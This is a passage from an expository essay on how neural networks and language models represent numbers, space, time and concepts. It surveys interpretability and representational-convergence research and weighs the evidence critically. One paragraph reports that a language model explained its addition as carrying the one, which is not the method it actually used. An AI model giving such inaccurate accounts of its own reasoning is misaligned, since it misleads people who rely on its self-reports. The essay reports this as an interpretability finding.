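Nanda and colleagues checked that the network uses these dials by removing them from its activity. Accuracy fell when they removed the few speeds the network relied on, but not when they removed the rest. The network was trained only on pairs of symbols and their correct sums, with no text, clocks or trigonometry, so the circular structure came from the addition table itself.

People don't add this way. To find the time five hours after nine o'clock, they count forward, or add to get 14 and then subtract 12. But although the network's procedure is unfamiliar, every step uses concepts taught in school trigonometry.

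A probe that found the circle would not have revealed this procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that some networks trained on the same task also arrange numbers in a circle, but then take the midpoint of the two numbers being added. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420 again. This method fails on a single dial when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The researchers had to study the calculation as well as the representation to distinguish the two methods.

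Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, later found similar circles in three language models that add numbers below 100. Each model encodes a number roughly as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In 47 + 38, for example, the last digits sit at 252 and 288 degrees on the circle that repeats every 10. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. When the researchers replaced a model's activity with the values predicted by the helix, much of its effect on the answer remained, so the models do use this structure. How they combine the helices for the two numbers is less certain.

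The human contribution is easier to see here, because features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers suit base ten, which is a human convention. Pretraining on text seems to matter too. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on addition from scratch did not develop the features that repeat at short intervals and was less accurate. Giving it number embeddings from a pretrained model largely fixed this.

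Other models add numbers differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the size of the sum, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. It had learned this explanation from human text, but not the method it actually used. So a model's own account of its arithmetic is poor evidence of whether it calculates as people do.

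### Latitude and longitude

The best-known probing study of space is *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They gave Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of tens of thousands of places, and fitted probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. On places around the world that were not used in the fitting, the probe for the largest model explained about 91% of the variation in coordinates. The estimates formed a recognisable world map.

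A probe's good score on unseen places may partly reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model represents. If the probe learns that activity typical of Spanish names goes with the coordinates of central Spain, it will place an unfamiliar Spanish village fairly well even if the model doesn't represent where in Spain the village is. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out whole countries or states when training the probe. The errors grew considerably, but the probe still did better than chance, which suggests that the model encodes some of the geography and the probe learned the rest from its training coordinates.

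A probe is itself trained, so its success may reflect what it has learned rather than what the network represents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed giving words random labels and checking whether the same probe can learn those too. If it can, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. Restricting probes to weighted sums helps, but a probe that weights thousands of numbers can still learn a great deal.

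Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual units whose activity followed latitude, longitude or date, which suggests that the coordinates aren't just a product of the probe. *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that models use them. Altering the spatial information inside two smaller language models changed their next-word predictions and their performance on a geography task. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) reports further internal features whose responses to place names form geographical patterns.

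The models had no direct experience of places, so they must have learned their map from text. A much simpler method can do so too. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (2009), Louwerse and Zwaan estimated the relative positions of large American cities from the way newspapers used their names. This works because cities near each other tend to appear in similar contexts. A model could therefore recover real distances indirectly, from their effect on what people write, even if nobody had written down a coordinate.

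Coordinates for cities also don't amount to a map that a traveller could rely on. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always suggested legal turns and found valid routes, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those suggestions contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. Closing just 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, whereas someone who knew the city's layout would have taken a detour.

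### Grid-like units

Navigation networks learn from movement instead of text. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track its position in a simulated enclosure from its speed and turns. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed regularly repeating patterns of activity like those of grid cells in rats. A simulated agent that used this network could take shortcuts, and silencing the most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing others. This looked like strong evidence that any system that had to learn to navigate would develop the same solution as the brain.

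Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, argued that the grid-like units resulted from the researchers' design choices. The researchers had trained their networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells rather than a pair of coordinates. Schaeffer's team trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly 90% learned to track their position, but only about 10% of those developed any grid-like units. The grids depended on place-cell responses with a ring of inhibition around the peak and a carefully chosen width. No grids appeared when the networks had to output coordinates.

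Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which settings would produce grids, and that most of the 11,000 networks used settings where it predicted none. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but thousands of networks still learned to find their way around without grids, so navigation alone is not enough to produce them. In 2023, Schaeffer and other colleagues obtained grids without any simulated place cells by training networks directly to give different places distinct codes and to meet several other requirements. So there may be good reasons for a brain to use grids, but they come from demands more specific than navigation. All of these experiments simulated a flat world, so they don't show whether the networks had to represent space in two dimensions.

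### Years and weekdays

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read dates, such as the year a historical figure died, as well as places. In 2026 Li, Yang and colleagues asked in *The Other Mind* whether language models treat years in the distant past or future as closer together, much as people find large numbers harder to tell apart. They had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, six sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of Llama 3, all from 2024 or early 2025.

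The researchers compared the ratings with three measures of distance. The first depends on the ratio of the two years as plain numbers. The second counts how many digits have to change, so that 1999 is closer to 1899 than to 2000. The third measures each year from a reference year *R*. For two years *i* and *j* on the same side of *R*, it is:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = | log |*R* − *i*| − log |*R* − *j*| |

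If *R* is 2025, the distance between 2015 and 2005 is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69. The distance between 1825 and 1815 is log 210 − log 200, or about 0.05. Both gaps are ten years, but the older one is about a fourteenth as large on this logarithmic scale.

The third measure fitted the ratings best for most models, and the pattern was clearest in the larger ones. When the prompt used the word "number" instead of "year", the plain numerical measure usually fitted best. However, Li and colleagues fixed *R* at 2025 because letting it vary generally gave results they couldn't interpret. A separate method, which looked for the period where neighbouring years seemed least alike, gave 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for the largest Llama model. So the reference point is somewhere in the recent past, but the exact year is uncertain.

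Li and colleagues propose three causes. First, some units respond more to years than to other numbers, and in the larger models their average activity is lowest near the present and rises roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. Second, the layers seem to build the pattern in stages, with early ones encoding years as plain numbers and later ones encoding distance from the reference year. Third, the training text covers years unevenly. Li and colleagues used three separate embedding models as a guide to what that text is like, and these also placed years in the distant past close together, and future years closer still, probably because people have written about few distinct events in them.

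The third cause may explain most of the effect. A model trained on much text about 2005 and 2015, and very little that separates 1815 from 1825, would rate the older pair as more alike without any sense of time. The evidence from the layers is also weaker than it looks, because the probes read the activity just before the model gave its rating, when late layers would have to contain something close to that rating. Li and colleagues didn't alter the year-sensitive units to see whether the ratings changed, and they compared the models with a general law of human perception instead of with people doing the same task. Ratings of calendar years also aren't evidence about the sense of duration.

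Days of the week provide better evidence that models use such representations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the seven days in a circle, and the twelve months in another. When they changed a model's position on the weekday circle while it worked out questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, its answers changed accordingly, so the model was using the circle to calculate. But nothing in nature repeats every seven days in the way this circle requires. The models learned the week from people, and a model that learned only from what the Awetý traditionally say about time would have had no week to represent.

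## Do separately trained networks converge on the same representation?

*Representational convergence* is the tendency of separately trained systems to relate the same inputs to one another in the same way. Language models could all learn from text to represent the seven-day week as a circle and still share little with a network trained on photographs. To compare such different systems, researchers give them matching inputs and check whether the inputs that are close together in one system are also close together in the other.

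### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for reality. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either will come to represent the reality that produced them.

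Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Second, if a best representation exists, small networks may end up with different approximations of it, while large ones can all get close to it. Third, a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and there are fewer of those. All three causes would make networks converge on whatever representation best fits their data, whether or not the data show the world accurately.

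Some of the evidence comes from joining networks together. Lenc and Vedaldi connected the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple trained link. The combination still worked well, although one network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. For their own tests, Huh and colleagues used *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each input *i*, they found the *k* inputs whose embeddings were closest to it in each network, and calculated the share that the two sets *N₁* and *N₂* had in common:

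overlap = average over all *i* of |*N₁*(*i*) ∩ *N₂*(*i*)| / *k*

Suppose *k* is 3 and the input is a photograph of a beagle. If one network's nearest neighbours are a spaniel, a wolf and a fox, and the other's are a spaniel, a fox and a cat, the overlap for the beagle is two thirds. With 1,000 inputs and a *k* of 10, two unrelated networks would score 10/999 on average, or about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared how 78 image networks represented 1,000 photographs of places, and grouped the networks by how many of 19 other visual tasks they performed well. The most competent networks had more similar representations to each other than the weak ones did. However, most of the 78 were small networks, many of them trained on artificial images, while the larger and more modern ones were trained mostly on photographs. The most competent networks therefore probably also had the most similar training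 data.

The more surprising test compared image networks with language models trained only on text. The image networks received 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, and the language models received the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the image networks. The overlap reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so the two kinds of network shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. This was about 16 times the chance level for a single comparison. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Missing information explains some of it, since agreement rose when the captions described the pictures in more detail.

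### An argument from what occurs together

Huh and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect a common endpoint. It concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, the best embeddings for this task make the similarity of *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to their *pointwise mutual information*:

*K*(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) · *P*(*b*))]

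Suppose it is raining at 10% of moments and someone is holding an open umbrella at 10% of moments. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide at 1% of moments. If they actually coincide at 5%, *K* is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose one network learns from photographs of these events and another from written reports of them. If each event always leaves one distinctive trace in the photographs and one in the reports, the traces occur together exactly as often as the events do. Both networks will therefore learn the same table of similarities.

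Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. The caption "a dog" fits millions of photographs, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to imagine an image that expresses a belief in freedom of speech. They expect representations to agree only to the extent that images and text contain the same information. They tested this on real data by comparing colours that occur together in photographs with colour words that occur together in text. Both gave a layout roughly like CIELAB. But Loyola and colleagues found only weak agreement with CIELAB in text-only language models, so the match may depend on the choice of colours and models.

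### Why large networks can look more alike than they are

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One of these scores, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only between neighbours.

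Part of the problem is width, the number of values in each embedding. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all nearly the same distance apart. Two networks that placed their inputs at random would both make each input similar to itself and about equally unlike everything else, so their tables of similarities would look alike. For two unrelated random embeddings, the expected CKA score is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the score would be about 0.5 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.89 at a width of 8,000. Real embeddings are more structured, so width probably inflates their scores less.

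Similarity scores can also be inflated by depth. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. The best of 2,304 scores will tend to be higher than the best of 144 by chance alone.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data. They pair each picture with a random caption, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width and depth of the networks unchanged. They then find the best score over all pairs of layers, as before, and repeat this many times. The threshold *c* is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. A real score *s* above the threshold becomes:

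*s*′ = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Scores below the threshold become 0. If the threshold is 0.5 and the best real score is 0.6, for example, the corrected score is 0.2. Neighbour overlap needs much less correction because its chance level depends on *k* and *n*, not on the width of the networks.

Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairings of image and language models using the Wikipedia pictures and captions. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it, and the corrected graphs showed no systematic rise with model size. For another global measure, which rotates and scales one set of embeddings to fit the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure how consistently agreement rises with capability, not how strong the agreement is.

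The correction has little effect on the original experiments, which relied on neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues had also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They reasoned that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. But the correction does narrow the conclusion. Gröger and colleagues propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that capable networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them. Similarly, a metro map and a street map of the same city might both show which stations are close together, though only the street map is drawn to scale.

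### Neighbours, trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while measures such as CKA are global and depend on them. The global scores might have failed because they depend on exact distances, not because they are global.

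They therefore built a global measure. A *minimum spanning tree* joins all the inputs with the smallest total length of links and no loops, so 1,024 inputs need 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths. Suppose a network puts pictures of dogs in one cluster and pictures of ships in another. Each dog's ten nearest neighbours may all be dogs, so the neighbour lists don't show how the clusters are connected, but the tree has to include a link between a dog and a ship.

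After the same correction by shuffling, all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly more than chance on both measures. The tree scores also generally rose with model size. Pairs with higher neighbour scores tended to have higher tree scores, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it may seem. The link from each input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, and these links make up more than half of it. Two networks could therefore share many links while disagreeing about how the clusters connect. You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short and that the tree doesn't capture all of the global geometry. A more demanding test would count only the links that join separate clusters.

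You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. They first put each network's distances, *D₁* and *D₂*, on a common scale, and gave each shared link a credit of:

credit = exp(−|log *D₁* − log *D₂*| / *τ*)

A smaller *τ* makes the requirement stricter. The table shows how much credit a link gets when it is 10% longer in one network than in the other, and the average agreement that remains across the 204 pairs.

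| *τ* | Credit for a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distance requirement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 6% | 5% |

The scores necessarily fall as *τ* shrinks, because the formula penalises every mismatch more heavily. The advantage of larger models also faded, which is more informative. The average rank correlation between a language model's size and its neighbour agreement was 0.91 with no distance requirement, 0.74 when *τ* was 1, and 0.29 when *τ* was 0.0001. So larger networks are more alike in which things they place near each other, but there is much less sign that they are converging on exact distances. You et al. found the same pattern when they compared videos with text.

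The studies by Huh, Gröger and You all used the same set of Wikipedia pictures and captions and largely the same models, so they are good checks on each other's methods but not three independent confirmations. The language models in the main comparison date from 2023 or earlier, so the studies don't show how far today's much more capable models agree.

### Shared attributes as the common structure

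In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) try to explain why neighbours match across networks more than distances do. They doubt the explanation from pointwise mutual information, partly because photographs and texts may not contain the same patterns of co-occurrence. They propose instead that an embedding is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the object, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every network, but each network has its own direction and strength for each attribute.

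Suppose a lemon is yellow, sour and a fruit, a lime is green, sour and a fruit, and a canary is yellow and a bird. If the attributes' directions are at right angles and every strength is 1, the similarity of two things is the number of attributes they share, so the lemon scores 2 with the lime and 1 with the canary. If a second network gives colours a strength of 1.3, the lemon's similarity to the canary rises to 1.3 × 1.3, or 1.69, while its similarity to the lime stays at 2. The two networks therefore agree that the lime is the lemon's nearest neighbour but differ on how similar the lemon is to the canary.

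Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that re-express each embedding with a few features chosen from thousands. They compared 30 sets of embeddings from text, image and mixed models. The sparse features usually matched more closely across models than the original embeddings did, especially between models of different kinds. The match was also closer for common words than for rare ones, roughly as expected if noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word four times as common has half as much noise.

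These results support the account, but they don't show where the attributes come from. A language model may learn that lemons are yellow because people often write it. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and sparse autoencoders have known faults, such as features that mix several meanings. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the underlying assumption in general terms: all observations come from one hidden space, and learning reverses the process that produced them. It adds that many methods for comparing and extracting concepts implicitly assume this, so their success can't count as independent evidence for it.

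### Agreement with reality or with people

Networks could agree because people took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. Agreement alone would then not show that the shared representation is accurate, just as two newspapers printing the same news agency story does not show that the story is true.

The philosophers Ramidi and Scharp make this objection in detail in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). They accept that embeddings from different sources share a structure, and some of the evidence they cite doesn't depend on a similarity score. Schnaus and colleagues matched categories of images to words using only the distances within each set, with no examples of correct pairs. Their method correctly classified 51% of pictures from a standard set of ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. But Ramidi and Scharp deny that this shared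 structure represents reality at its most fundamental. They take no position on whether it is accurate or whether agreement is growing.

One of their examples is the word "dragon". English and Portuguese embeddings both place it near the words for serpents and monsters, and embeddings of pictures do much the same. Dragons don't exist, so the agreement must have some other source. Another example comes from John Locke. If someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in the same bowl of water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Many words may similarly describe how things affect people, and if networks represented those words in the same way, the similarity would reflect facts about people.

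Ramidi and Scharp propose that networks converge because people create the training data. People mention or photograph together the things they experience together, and networks learn these patterns. The world still plays an indirect role, because it helps cause that experience. Huh and colleagues' three explanations also fit this view, because networks with more tasks, more capacity and a preference for simplicity could just as well converge on a model of human experience.

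The objection is strongest against the claim that networks converge on the fundamental structure of reality, but Huh and colleagues may not need that claim. They define the endpoint of convergence much more modestly, as a model of the events that produce the data, and add that an "event" could be just a label that links observations. But they also write of recovering the actual world outside Plato's cave, and agreement between networks isn't enough to show that they do.

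*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what an internal state is about, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a representation. The shuffling test makes chance an unlikely explanation of the neighbour results, but it can't show whether a state stands for lemons, for pictures of lemons or for what people say about lemons, because all three usually occur together.

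### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could build a simulated world whose true structure they know, and fill it with simulated reporters who describe it in a biased way. The reporters might photograph and write about two animals only during the day, when the animals look and act alike, even though they behave quite differently at night. One group of networks would learn from the reports, another from the reporters' photographs, and a third from sensors that scan the world at all hours, without anyone deciding what to record.

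If networks agree because they share human data, the first two groups should represent the animals as near neighbours, while the third should separate them. Agreement within the first two groups could then grow as the networks get larger without making their representations more accurate. If the world's structure is enough to produce agreement, the sensor-trained networks should still converge with the others on everything the reporters' bias leaves intact, even with a different design and no shared data.

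The sensors would have to capture enough information about the same scenes, since two networks can't represent something similarly if one of them can't detect it. The experimenters would also need to apply the shuffling correction and compare untrained networks to measure how much similarity comes from design alone. Networks that learn from action could provide a similar test in the real world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examines whether learning to predict how an action will change a situation pushes networks towards a common structure, which earlier work had left largely unexplored. A robot's sensor readings can be used without human descriptions, although people still choose the robot and where it goes.

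### Comparisons with brains

Brains can help test for convergence because nobody built them to resemble neural networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the Platonic hypothesis to predict that, if brains also represent the structure of the world, whatever brings models closer to that structure should also bring them closer to brain activity. A positive result would not be conclusive, however, because language models learn from text that human brains produced.

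Ramidi and Scharp review several comparisons between AI models and the brain. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a linear mapping between GPT-2's embeddings and activity in a frontal language area, using about 90% of the words people heard. The mapping then predicted the activity for the remaining words. Ryskina and colleagues studied brain areas that respond similarly to a concept whether people see it as a sentence, a cloud of words or a picture. The patterns of similarity in these areas significantly matched the patterns in 15 language and vision-language models.

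A statistically significant match can still be very small. When He and colleagues compared two kinds of word embedding with electrical brain activity in people listening to stories, the average correlations were about 0.06 and 0.09. The larger one accounts for less than 1% of the variation, though noise in the recordings must explain some of the rest. Gröger and colleagues also cite research showing that fitting many dimensions can inflate such scores, and that the choice of measure can change which models seem most like the brain.

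Studies of monkeys rule out language as a common source. Cichy and colleagues compared human brain signals with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as both viewed the same 92 pictures of objects. The patterns of similarity in the two species matched within about a seventh of a second. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects could predict neural responses in the higher visual cortex of macaques. Macaques don't read, so this match can't come from shared text. But people and macaques inherited similar visual systems, and people chose both the test pictures and the labels that the networks learned. Huh and colleagues also cite work showing that training data has a large effect on how well a network matches the brain.

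## How far do human data and design hold AI systems to human categories?

If separately trained networks agree because people supplied their data, the same data might keep them from forming categories of their own. Human influence could make a representation impossible to learn with any amount of training, or it could only make human-like representations more likely because they are easier or more rewarding to learn. Few human influences rule a representation out completely, but a system can't represent a difference that never affects its input. If a network receives temperatures rounded to whole degrees, for example, it can't distinguish 20.1 from 20.2.

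### Text

A model trained only on text could never distinguish two smells that people describe identically in every context. But anything that affects what people write can leave a trace in the text, even if nobody has a word for it, as the positions of cities do in newspapers. Training on text therefore rules out few representations, but it makes human categories more likely, because the model learns by predicting words that people chose. For example, people write that robins and sparrows nest, sing and lay eggs, so a model that represents the two birds similarly will predict the next word better.

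Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, measured how human-like language models' concepts are. They gave the models descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them supply the word. With 24 examples in the prompt, Meta's Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers took the model's internal activity just before the answer as its representation of the concept.

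They then used these representations to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The human choices come from a collection of 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). The model's representations predicted 63.2% of the choices, compared with 33% for guessing and 48.1% for an older kind of word embedding. Because people disagree with each other, even an ideal predictor could predict only about 67.7%. The model also shared some oddities of human judgment, such as placing processed food near natural things and human body parts near man-made objects.

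Researchers can also work backwards from such choices to the dimensions behind them. In the standard method, which *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) describes, each object has a score on each dimension. The similarity *s* of two objects is the product of their scores on each dimension, added up over all dimensions. The probability that someone finds *i* and *j* the most similar pair, and so picks *k* as the odd one out, is:

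*P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*sᵢⱼ*) / (exp(*sᵢⱼ*) + exp(*sᵢₖ*) + exp(*sⱼₖ*))

Suppose a needle scores 1 for metallic and 1 for textile, a spoon scores 1 for metallic, and a scarf scores 1.5 for textile. The needle then has a similarity of 1 to the spoon and 1.5 to the scarf, while the spoon and scarf have a similarity of 0. People should pick the spoon as the odd one out 55% of the time, the scarf 33% and the needle 12%. A program fits the scores to best explain millions of real choices. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that the dimensions found this way for people include metallic, animal-related and textile.

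In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such choices from AI models instead of people. They derived 66 dimensions from these choices, and objects clustered along them much as they do for people. Xinhua (2025) reports that the dimensions correlated strongly with activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, and that models trained on images as well as text made the most human-like choices.

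These results show that text, especially together with images, is enough for models to learn much of how people group everyday objects. They don't show that the models lack other categories, because Du's dimensions summarise the models' choices rather than everything they represent, and the questions covered only familiar, named objects.

### Smells, movements and typical birds

The resemblance is weaker for things people know through their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales and compared their ratings with people's. Seven scales measured properties such as how pleasant or arousing a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through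 actions of a body part, such as the hands or feet.

For each scale, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with a person and how well two people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did.

| Model | Training data | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Motor scales (of 5) |
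|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people associate with vision, and Gemini's improvement on PaLM followed a similar but weaker pattern. This suggests that learning from images helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, and Gemini still failed on every sensory scale. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

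Words still contain a lot of information about the senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were, and the answers reproduced both the colour wheel and the spiral that describes how people hear musical pitch (*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, 2024). Ciaccio and Rinaldi point out that people also learn some concepts from words alone (*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, 2025).

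An experiment suggests that even limited experience of colour affects which colours people associate with words. Savchuk (2025), in *Blood Is Red, Math Is Blue*, describes how researchers asked over 500 men with normal vision, over 150 colour-blind men and GPT-3.5 which colours went with various words. Both the men and the model linked "math" with blue. For the made-up word "gricker", people most often chose grey, while the model chose green. Overall, the two groups of men agreed more with each other than either did with the model.

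In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings from more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. For every model, clustering the items by their embeddings produced groups that matched human categories well above chance. But the embeddings poorly reflected differences people see within categories, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. For most models, human typicality ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with the similarity between an item's embedding and that of its category name.

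Shani and colleagues also scored how efficiently the categories compress the items:

*L* = *I*(*X*;*C*) + *β* · *D*

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is, and *D* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. The researchers set *β* to 1. As with colour words, finer categories require more bits but usually reduce *D*. A lower score means better compression, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly.

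This conclusion seems too strong. The clustering program works by making *D* small, which gave the models' clusters an advantage. Zaslavsky and colleagues found human colour vocabularies nearly optimal when they measured distances with a model of human vision, so human categories may look wasteful here partly because *D* measures distances between the models' embeddings. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, though a model might still rate typicality well if asked. Shani and colleagues needed access to the embeddings, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

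### Image labels and features people can't see

A network trained to choose among 1,000 image labels can't give any other answer, but its embeddings can still contain distinctions that the labels ignore. The labels seem mainly to sharpen groupings that form without them. Jensen (2025) describes a study by Lenka Tetkova and colleagues that tested whether concepts in networks occupy *convex* regions, in which everything on the straight line between any two members is also a member. The regions were fairly convex after the networks learned general patterns from unlabelled data, and became more convex when the networks then learned a labelled task.

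Labels also don't determine how a network recognises a category. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that were too slight for people to notice but caused a network to put each one in a different category, such as classifying a dog as a cat. They labelled every picture with the network's wrong answer, trained a new network on these pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

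The new network could only have learned this from the tiny changes, because the visible content of the pictures gave no useful clue to the labels. In a stricter version, the visible content was misleading, because each picture was labelled with the category after its own on a list. The new network was still right 44% of the time. The invisible patterns must therefore occur in ordinary pictures of cats and help to identify them. Some may be quirks of how people collected or processed the photographs, but they are predictive within that collection, and training on human labels rewarded the network for using them.

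In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a network treats two inputs as the same and people don't. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as a natural picture or recording did. The network then put both in the same category. When the researchers matched a later layer, people usually couldn't recognise the artificial version.

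People have blind spots of this kind too, since physically different mixtures of light can look exactly the same yellow. Feather's team showed that the networks' blind spots are different from ours. Other networks also often failed to recognise the artificial pictures and sounds, so these are better evidence of each network's quirks than of non-human categories that networks share. Training the networks to withstand tiny changes to their input made the artificial pictures and sounds easier for people to recognise, so designers can make human-like categories more likely without changing the labels.

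### Orbits without gravity

Accurate prediction might seem to require the concepts that people use to explain the same events. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses *m₁* and *m₂* of the two bodies and the distance *r* between them:

*F* = *G* · *m₁* · *m₂* / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, even for systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar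 systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 · *m₁*)), which does not depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simple comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

The comparison wasn't quite fair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so the network couldn't have worked out the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each system it was tested on. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and that network didn't lead to Newton's law either.

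The researchers ran a small test on three language models whose training data presumably covered Newton's law many times: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor.

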